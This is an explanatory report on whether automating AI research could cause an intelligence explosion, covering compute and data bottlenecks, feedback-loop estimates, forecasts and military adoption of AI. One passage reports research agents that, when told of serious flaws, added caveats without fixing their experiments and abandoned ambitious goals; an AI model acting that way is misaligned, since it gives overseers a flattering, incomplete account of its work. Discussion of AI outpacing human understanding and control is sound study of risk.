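In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers raised compute as a possible limit 11 times. Some considered it an engineering problem that companies could solve by scaling up, while others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected little from either alone but a lot from both, that would suggest researchers and compute are complements.

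### Improvements that work only at large scale

Compute could also limit the loop through the algorithms. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made the pre-training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from. They replaced one component of a small transformer at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance.

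Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested each gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes together, including the move from an older design called the LSTM to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even allowing for inventions they had not tested, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

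The missing progress seems to depend on scale. In experiments that trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating along the growth in compute among notable models up to 2023 could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move to transformers contributed a factor of 352 and a better balance between model size and training data contributed another 3.7, which together make up 88 per cent of the doublings in that total.

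The compute behind those models was growing about fourfold a year, so an algorithm that works best at large scale looked better every year even if nobody improved it. Historical estimates of r may therefore be too high for a loop with a fixed stock of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 achieves nothing until the company gets more chips.

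They also reply that companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning large runs. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for different improvements, as university laboratories with small budgets already do. This is plausible, but universities were working at small scale throughout the period in which small-scale gains stayed below a hundredfold. A better reason for doubt is that a leading company's fixed stock of chips would be enormous, so the company would keep the benefits of scale it already has. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a commercial model, and their study covers only pre-training. It is good evidence that past gains depended on scale but weak evidence about which gains remain.

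### Data and the fields where answers are easy to check

One interviewed researcher saw no limit to self-improvement except perhaps data, which "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". Language models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Expert demonstrations won't make up the shortfall indefinitely, because people may struggle to produce useful examples for a system better than they are.

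In code and mathematics, a model can produce its own training data because a program can check its attempts. The supply of data then depends mainly on compute and on new problems, which people or AI systems can set. Much of AI research works the same way, since an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improved.

In biology, the check usually happens in a laboratory. A model can propose a thousand drug molecules in an afternoon, but finding out which ones work requires growing cells, testing animals and eventually treating patients. The results are slow, expensive and noisy. A faster model would propose more molecules but would not speed up the growth of the cells used to test them.

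A shortage of data might therefore narrow an acceleration more than slow it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind. AI systems could keep getting better at programming, mathematics and AI research while improving only slowly at messier subjects. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. But they add that a narrow system might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples or keep learning while in use, and the slower fields could then catch up quickly.

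Researchers disagree about how much of AI's past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one analysis that credits most algorithmic progress to better data, and another that finds most of it came from using the same data more efficiently. If the first is right, AI systems would need to take over preparing data as well. Some of that work, such as filtering poor text out of the training set, gives only a one-off gain. Building practice problems for reinforcement learning looks easier to expand, and AI systems could help with it.

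### Tasks that resist automation

When AI speeds up part of a job, the rest takes up a growing share of the time. Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally concerned computers that split a calculation among many processors, gives the overall speed-up as

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) describes the part that nobody can split up as setting a hard upper bound on the gains from parallel computing. If AI does 80 per cent of AI research ten times as fast, the whole becomes 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times as fast. If AI did that 80 per cent instantly, the whole would still be only five times as fast.

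Human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once engineers were merging eight times as much code per day. Unless they worked longer hours, people could spend at most an eighth as much time on each line as before. A Claude reviewer now does part of the job, but it would have missed most of the bugs behind earlier incidents. Anthropic can have people keep reading the code, which slows the work, or it can merge more code that only an AI system has checked. Other companies will presumably face the same choice.

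Amdahl's law is too pessimistic in one respect, because it allows no trade-off between tasks. In Tadepalli's model, extra work on one research task can partly make up for too little work on another. The most that research can speed up is then

(1 / (1 − p))^(1/(1−σ))

where σ now measures substitution between tasks. If σ is 0, this is Amdahl's ceiling, which is 5 when p is 80 per cent. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the ceiling is about 62. The difference is huge, and the 0.61 comes from an economic model of automation in general, not from data on AI research. Tadepalli considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible.

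Both ceilings rise as AI takes over more tasks. If p goes from 80 to 90 per cent, Amdahl's ceiling doubles to 10 and Tadepalli's rises about sixfold. How quickly they rise therefore depends on how fast the remaining human share shrinks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues study this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), using a model where progress in one field of research, such as software, also makes researchers in other fields more productive, and where higher economic output pays for more research. They found that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years.

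That result shows that a few tasks that are hard to automate need not stop the loop, but not that automation will be fast enough. The singularity follows from the model's equations and would not occur if each generation took some minimum time. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay difficult for AI or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

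The difficulty of judging ideas could slow the loop. Many of the researchers in the interview study thought AI lacked creativity, but two argued that AI systems can already generate plenty of ideas and that the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad.

Some evidence also suggests that AI agents quickly run out of improvements they can find by themselves. METR had an agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The agent found its first improvements much more cheaply, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The researchers suggest that AI quickly finds the improvements within its ability, then has to become more capable before it can find more. The agent's results come from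 a single run, and a newer model might get further.

AI progress could come in spurts if AI can improve only some parts of AI development. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each responsible for half the computing cost, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45 per cent, but making it a thousand times as efficient cuts it by just under 50 per cent. Some processes are also close to a natural limit. If a piece of code already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, it can only become twice as fast. Progress would look explosive while AI was improving the parts it could, then slow down until AI learned to help with the others.

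Even research that AI can do entirely may not divide neatly among millions of researchers. In the standard growth model with λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast, so a year of research takes less than nine hours. Many single experiments take longer than that. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that the model may fail for such large workforces, citing the economist Philip Trammell's *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026). Some steps depend on the results of earlier ones, and hardware can run only so fast. These limits would set a maximum speed of research, which the standard model leaves out.

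### The length of training runs

A frontier training run can last three months or more, and adding researchers does not shorten it. If every improvement had to wait for a new run, the loop could repeat only about four times a year. Chan, Winter and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much this would slow progress.

Developers have two ways round the delay caused by long training runs. They can keep improving a model they have already trained, with further reinforcement learning or better tools, and use each improved version for research immediately. They can also use more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability in a shorter run. In an early example, discoveries by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, cut the training time of the company's language models by 1 per cent, according to Whitfill and Wu. That saving is small, and it is unclear how far either approach can go.

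Long runs are also partly a choice. Imagine a developer with a fixed set of chips that wants the best possible model by a certain date and has to stick with the methods it has when the run begins. Starting later means better methods but less time to train. If methods double in efficiency every d months, the best length for the run is

d / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × d

With a doubling every 4.5 months, the longest training run worth doing lasts about six and a half months. With a doubling every month, it lasts only about six weeks, because a longer run would finish with badly outdated methods. Faster progress therefore gives developers a reason to train for less time. The calculation leaves out the weeks they spend preparing a run and testing the finished model, which might become the larger part of the delay.

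### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the work. By self-sustaining acceleration they mean that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. What matters is whether an improvement in AI leads to an equal or larger improvement in the next round. They write the condition as a product of three numbers:

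(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, so the return is 1. They estimate the third number at 6.5 from Epoch AI's capabilities index, where doubling a model's effective compute adds about 4.5 points. The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index has to increase research effort by about 15 per cent.

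To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the older model gave researchers no uplift and the newer one gave the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, each point increased the uplift by about 9 per cent. On these figures, the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

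That conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, and putting the others into the same formula moves the threshold a long way:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pre-training at small scale | about 42% |
| 2.5 times | Pre-training at frontier scale | about 18% |
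| 3 times (baseline) | Pre-training | about 15% |
| 10 times | All stages of development | about 7% |

The gain of 9 per cent per point meets the threshold under the highest estimate, but it is probably too high because it treats labour uplift as research effort. If labour and compute count equally, as in Cotra's calculation, a fourfold labour uplift only doubles research effort. Each point then adds about 4 per cent, which is below every threshold in the table. The fourfold figure also came from people using Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

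The 9 per cent figure is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has almost certainly been rising. The uplift that Anthropic's staff reported roughly tripled between March and November 2026. If the company's models gained fewer than about seven points over that period, the gain per point would exceed the 15 per cent threshold. However, the November figure comes from informal polls and still measures only labour.

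Two co-authors, writing for METR, called the paper's calibration very loose and a first draft. They also did not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, which fits METR's later finding that Anthropic faced no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. Only the companies have the most useful missing figures, such as how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. OpenAI has disclosed that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work grew a hundredfold in the first half of 2026, but outsiders can't use that in the formula without knowing the starting share.

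### Chips, electricity and money

If labour can't replace compute, the loop can keep accelerating only as fast as companies add chips. The total stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, more than tripling each year, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Part of that growth came from AI taking a larger share of the world's chips and investment, which can't continue indefinitely.

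A lack of money may slow the loop before technical limits do, a danger Cunningham and colleagues describe as running out of GDP. An industry that spent 1 per cent of a country's output and tripled its spending every year would need all of that output in a little over four years. Cheaper chips would delay that point, but spending cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely.

In the second feedback loop in Davidson and colleagues' model, AI could also speed up economic growth. Better AI systems earn more money, which pays for more chips and better AI systems. This is already happening within individual companies, as AI developers' revenue has been growing about threefold a year. However, investors still supply most of these developers' budgets, and gains elsewhere in the economy have been slow to appear. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported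 that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three. If investors came to share that view, they could stop funding chips while AI research was still speeding up.

Besides chips, data centres need land, electricity and the consent of the people who live nearby. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion, which is small beside the industry's total spending. Governments can also delay the release of a new model. The company could still use the model for its own research, but it would have to wait for the revenue that pays for its next data centre.

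## What researchers forecast and why they disagree

Forecasters disagree about when AI systems will be able to do all AI research and whether progress would keep accelerating once they could. Someone can expect full automation next year and still doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow. METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled led many forecasters to expect automation sooner, but it did much less to settle what would happen afterwards.

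### Superintelligence within about a year

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in every field) within a year. Cotra considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in the past couple of years.

The uncertain part is whether the acceleration will compound. Cotra reasons that AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. Labour uplift could therefore rise from tenfold to twentyfold whether progress accelerates explosively or stays at double its earlier pace.

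Mowshowitz also extrapolates to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year and sees no clear bottleneck, but says the estimates could be wrong, a bottleneck could appear, or companies or governments could stop the process. According to Salvaggio, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. On Patel's dates, automated AI research could come several years before superhuman ability in everything else.

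### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, a leading company fully automates coding and then builds superintelligence, both in 2027. The scenario included many numerical predictions, so Kokotajlo and his colleagues could later compare its pace with that of real progress.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that progress on the numerical measures was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they revised the 65 per cent figure to about 75 per cent. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. They were grading their own forecast, but they chose the less flattering of two ways to combine the results.

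Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's expected dates moved later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI system reaches this level when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

That shift came partly from data and partly from judgement. Kokotajlo used new measurements to shorten his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he cut the 80 per cent time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. With a doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

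It is unclear what time horizon would be enough to replace software engineers, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used the speed-up that AI gives to coding instead. They subtracted one, so that no help counts as zero, and extrapolated the result. The forecast date still depends on the speed-up chosen as the endpoint. As a rough illustration, the speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported rose from about 4 in March to about 12 in November, so the excess over one doubled about every 4.3 months. At that rate, the excess would reach 50 in about nine months and 500 in about two years.

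The group barely changed its dates in the August update, but changed them a great deal in response to METR's assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The term means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at 50 per cent.

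The five-month lead depends on a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI at Anthropic. METR's lower estimate for all developers implies a speed-up of about 1.3-fold, which would shrink or remove the lead.

Outside forecasters at FutureSearch studied the group's models in 2025 and predicted slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. They found the scenario far-fetched then, but a year later many of its specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality. The scenario has a good record so far on coding and on how AI companies would use it. Its predicted move from automated research to superintelligence is untested because the scenario set a later date for it.

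### Earlier automation without a certain explosion

Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at the research organisation Forethought, thinks METR's assessment is strong evidence that full automation will come sooner and moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages and considers how much the assessment changed his view of each.

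| Stage of the loop | Change in Davidson's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI provides more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought | A moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour |
| More labour produces more total research effort | Somewhat stronger | Progress roughly doubled before compute became a bottleneck |
| More research effort produces more capable AI | A little stronger | Some progress had become easier, for example through reinforcement learning |

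The first and third stages are competing explanations for the same acceleration. If AI did not make the researchers that much faster, each unit of research effort must have achieved more than expected. Both explanations make the loop look stronger than before.

At the second stage, Davidson argues that the doubling rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. If compute and labour had equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research output. In Cotra's calculation, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, which is at or above that limit. But with the lower estimate for all developers, algorithms would have to improve only about 1.6 times as fast, which is below the limit, so the bottleneck could still exist. Davidson also accepts that compute could become a constraint later, and that some algorithms may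 help only in ever larger training runs.

Davidson concludes that an explosion "could go either way". All three stages look stronger, but whether the loop sustains itself depends on their combined strength, which nobody has measured well. A revised version, published six days later, forecasts earlier automation only if METR's assessment is taken at face value. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, even if the pace never increases further, and he thinks society could not cope with that either.

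### Faster progress with people still in charge of direction

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, which the company thinks unlikely, progress stalls near today's level. In the second, AI does most of the development while people set the research directions and judge the results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and the available compute determines the pace. Anthropic thinks its evidence points to the second, in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

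This forecast assumes that AI gets much better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. According to Anthropic, Claude's success rate even on the company's most open-ended engineering tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude. But AI has also helped staff come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so choosing between them has become a larger part of the job.

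Anthropic argues that the acceleration would still compound if people did only the few per cent of the work that involves setting directions. That holds only if the human share of the work keeps shrinking. If people always had to do 5 per cent of the work at today's speed, research could become at most 20 times as fast, however good AI became at the rest. That would be an enormous change, but research would not keep accelerating.

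### The sceptical case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known sceptical position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution, but they think its effects will take decades because organisations adapt slowly. Factory owners gained little from electricity at first, when they used it only to replace steam engines, and redesigning factories around it took about 40 years.

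In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan allowed that something like recursive self-improvement could break the pattern, but argued that the framework is otherwise correct. He thinks companies can achieve some form of it in the laboratory, but that this would not automatically lead to humanlike intelligence or superintelligence. Curing a disease, for example, requires clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years, and faster AI research does not shorten them.

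That argument is strong for medicine but weaker for entirely digital work. An AI system can test a software flaw within minutes. The argument also concerns how quickly AI changes the world outside the laboratory, so it does not rule out very fast acceleration of AI development inside the laboratory.

In a September post, Narayanan pointed out that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship software only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects AI research to follow the same pattern, with people doing the hard-to-specify tasks between the automated ones. He also warned that researchers who use similar models may converge on similar ideas, so the field could discover less even though each researcher produces more.

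METR's assessment, published six weeks later, is evidence against part of this view because it found faster progress, not just more output. However, most of the benchmarks it used have answers that are easy to check, and Narayanan expects AI to be strongest on such tasks.

The best direct evidence for the sceptics comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers took questions from their own unpublished papers and graded AI agents' attempts to answer them. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power for each of two questions. They did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents spent less than half their budgets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out serious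 flaws, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew AI had written them. Both models are several months old, and Narayanan himself thinks newer ones may soon overcome these weaknesses.

Salvaggio raises a different objection, that the public has to rely on a company with a lot of money at stake. METR's assessment came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and Anthropic had removed the most informative evidence. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe its technology is improving faster than ever. That incentive is a good reason to want the evidence published, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. METR drew its own conclusions, and Anthropic told investors in an early November securities filing,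 where false claims carry legal penalties, that it might soon meet its threshold for doubled progress.

### What AI researchers told interviewers

The interview study in which researchers raised compute as a limit 11 times also shows how researchers disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and non-profits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. They covered how AI might automate AI research, what could limit it, how companies would use such systems, and the risks and remedies.

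Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen doubted that growth would be explosive because of technical constraints, so at least 11 held both views, and their concern did not depend on explosive growth. Seventeen worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, which could happen even if progress sped up and then held a constant pace.

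Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had repeatedly seen confident objections turn out to be false. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI, and sceptics noted that companies have an incentive to impress investors.

The sample cannot show how common these views are. Field and colleagues found participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and through personal recommendations, so people who already took the idea seriously were probably overrepresented. One researcher devised all the categories, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. The interviews took place before the acceleration that METR measured.

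### Why the same evidence supports different forecasts

Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, looked for the source of the disagreement at a workshop in July 2025. Participants came from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, concluded that they often talked past each other because they had different models of automation in mind:

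- **Explosion:** AI takes over a growing share of research, and each improvement makes the next one easier to reach.
- **Fizzle:** AI takes over a growing share of research, but the improvements become too small to keep the process going.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some tasks, while those it cannot do hold back the rest.
- **Expanding pie:** progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

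Supporters of each model can explain away evidence that seems to contradict it. In 2025, AI systems struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools that someone would soon fix. When AI automates more tasks, one side sees the feedback loop getting stronger and the other sees AI finishing the easy tasks before progress stalls. Toner and colleagues therefore think that new data may not settle the dispute, and that it may be hard to detect an explosion or rule one out in advance.

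Events since the interviews support this. One participant had named a 40-hour time horizon as a milestone, and another had named a tenfold boost to researchers. By late 2026 the best models had a time horizon of about a working week and Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a twelvefold boost, but the disagreement continued.

Evidence has still ruled out some specific claims. In 2025 Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that builds training data for coding agents, said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that AI models were "very far" from doing fairly simple software engineering on their own. They now do it routinely. His other claim, that automated research would not bring enormous progress without more compute, remains unresolved.

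### Which claims have evidence behind them

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined the letter's reasoning in August. It found empirical support for the claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research, but considered the claim uncertain. It found that the claims that this would pose serious risks, and that pacing is a good response, rest mostly on qualitative arguments, but it still recommended preparing for those risks.

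The institute found only limited evidence that partial automation was already speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that it was, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August. The institute also thought full automation might only keep progress at its existing rate, because people alone would have struggled to maintain it.

METR's assessment has since strengthened the case that AI is speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic. No one has yet made a comparable measurement of whether this acceleration can sustain itself, which is what the forecasts differ on most.

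### Observations that could separate the forecasts

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics for measuring automation, from benchmark scores to how companies divide their computing power. Toner and colleagues add progress on "messy" tasks, which have unclear goals and results that are hard to check. Several of these measures would differ depending on which forecast is right.

| What to measure | If the loop sustains itself | If people or chips limit the pace |
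|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Falls faster with each generation | Falls faster for a while, then at a steady rate |
| AI working alone compared with people and AI together | AI alone does as well | People and AI together still do better |
| How researchers spend their time | They have less and less to do that affects the result | They move to new tasks that AI cannot do |
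| Share of compute that runs AI researchers | Grows, and progress speeds up with it | Grows, but the AI researchers wait for experiments |
| Progress on messy tasks | Catches up with code and mathematics | Falls further behind |

The first measure matters most, provided that growth in the supply of chips and staff does not also speed up. If Anthropic's progress accelerates again during 2027, Cotra's extrapolation will look much stronger. If progress continues at its current pace, AI will have sped it up without starting an intelligence explosion.

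Other signs may come too late or be misleading. A company could stop relying on its researchers well before it stops hiring them, so staff numbers are a poor early warning. Compute could take up a larger share of research spending because AI is replacing people, or because the company is buying more chips.

Even good measurements don't determine when a company should slow down. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic publishes figures on its engineers' productivity and on AI's role in development, but has not set levels that would trigger limits. None of these figures shows whether staff still understand the research. One researcher Field and colleagues interviewed saw a basic difficulty in setting such thresholds, because the more precisely a threshold is defined, the less closely it matches the danger it stands for.

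Access to data is the other obstacle, because companies hold most of it and some of it would help competitors. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies confidentially report sensitive figures, such as how they use their compute, to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals. Toner and colleagues caution that strict disclosure laws could backfire if company lawyers then restrict what staff now share informally with officials.

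## How a lead in AI could become a military lead

Before an army can benefit from a better AI model, it needs the right to run the model. It then has to connect the model to secret data, test it, pay for it and train people to work with it. Any new weapon also has to be manufactured. AI can shorten some of these steps much more than others. A country with the world's best AI company could therefore lose its lead before its forces had gained much from it.

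### From the company to the forces

Private companies build the leading models, so even their home governments have to negotiate for access. Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out certain uses in mass surveillance of US citizens and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using the models for "all lawful purposes". When the talks failed, it designated the company a supply-chain risk and began replacing its models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

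Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whichever company made the model, because the leading company can change from month to month. Governments can also cut off other countries' access to models, including that of allies. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

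Once a military has access to an AI model, it has to make the model useful for secret work. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, complained that too much of its data was "stranded" in separate databases. He gave the armed services 30 days to list the data they had. An AI system can help clean and connect such data, but people have to authorize its access.

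Testing and procurement have been slow too. Microsoft needed 18 months to bring GPT-4 to the US government's secure cloud, according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy that requires suppliers to be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) says this will be a "primary procurement criterion", and that the strategy is the third of its kind in four years. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, also uses the strategy to order monthly progress reports on its main AI projects.

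The early results are mixed. The Pentagon's internal AI portal had almost 1.7 million users by July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). But ChatGPT joined the portal only on 31 August, and only for unclassified work, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) calls the addition "long-anticipated". A supplier's first approval probably takes longer than later updates, so the 30-day target could still prove realistic.

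The number of users is also a poor measure of how much they gain. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents or connect the model to email. This is one person's anonymous estimate, but it suggests that a military can have a good model and still miss most of its benefit.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thinks AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared the problem to being served a feast with your jaw wired shut. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that many of the national security leaders interviewed for it also saw adoption as the decisive factor.

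A larger survey by the Institute for Security and Technology had similar results. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) invited 350 people and received 111 responses between April and July 2026. Of the respondents, 87 per cent had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. When asked what would help or hinder the military's use of AI, they most often mentioned whether its people understood the technology. Many considered poorly connected data the main technical obstacle, ahead of computing power, and slow procurement came up in about a quarter of the answers on obstacles. One respondent expected the military that learns fastest to win even if its AI is slightly worse.

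These are informed opinions, but they don't represent national security officials in general. The researchers recruited respondents through their own professional networks, so the sample probably includes too many people who already saw AI as an important issue. All respondents were based in the United States. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe.

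The slowest step is developing and building weapons. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. Amdahl's law applies to arms programmes as much as to AI research. Suppose a weapon needs three years of design, two of testing and five of manufacture. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the total falls only from ten years to 7.3.

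| Step | What AI can speed up | What it can do little about |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Comparing models and suppliers | Contract disputes, court cases and government orders |
| Adaptation to secret work | Cleaning data and writing software | Permission to share data |
| Testing | Simulations and automated checks | Trials with real equipment and decisions about acceptable risk |
| Procurement | Paperwork | Budgets and legal approval |
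| Training | Practice scenarios and individual tuition | Exercises in which whole units learn to work differently |
| Manufacture | Design and production planning | Building factories, ships and warheads |

The last row does not apply to a model that analyses intelligence reports. An AI lead would therefore probably appear first in software, including cyber operations, and much later in ships and missiles. New software for existing weapons, such as drones, would fall in between.

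### Weapons planned for slower science

Slow manufacture causes a second problem if science speeds up. A military that orders a submarine today has to guess what an enemy will be able to detect in 50 years. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) describe defence planning as an attempt to keep the military's own development programmes in step with the scientific progress available to its enemies. The three researchers, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on American nuclear weapons, argue that AI will put the two out of step.

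They support this with cases where AI has already exceeded earlier rates of progress. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predictions for the most complex protein structures rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to match AlphaFold, the AI system that largely solved the problem a few years later. Another AI system identified nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, which would have taken about 160 years at the earlier rate of 2,500 a year.

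Both jumps are real, but the researchers picked them because they were large, so they are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up science on average. They are also predictions made on a computer. Before one of those compounds can improve a tank's armour, someone has to make it, test it and produce it in quantity.

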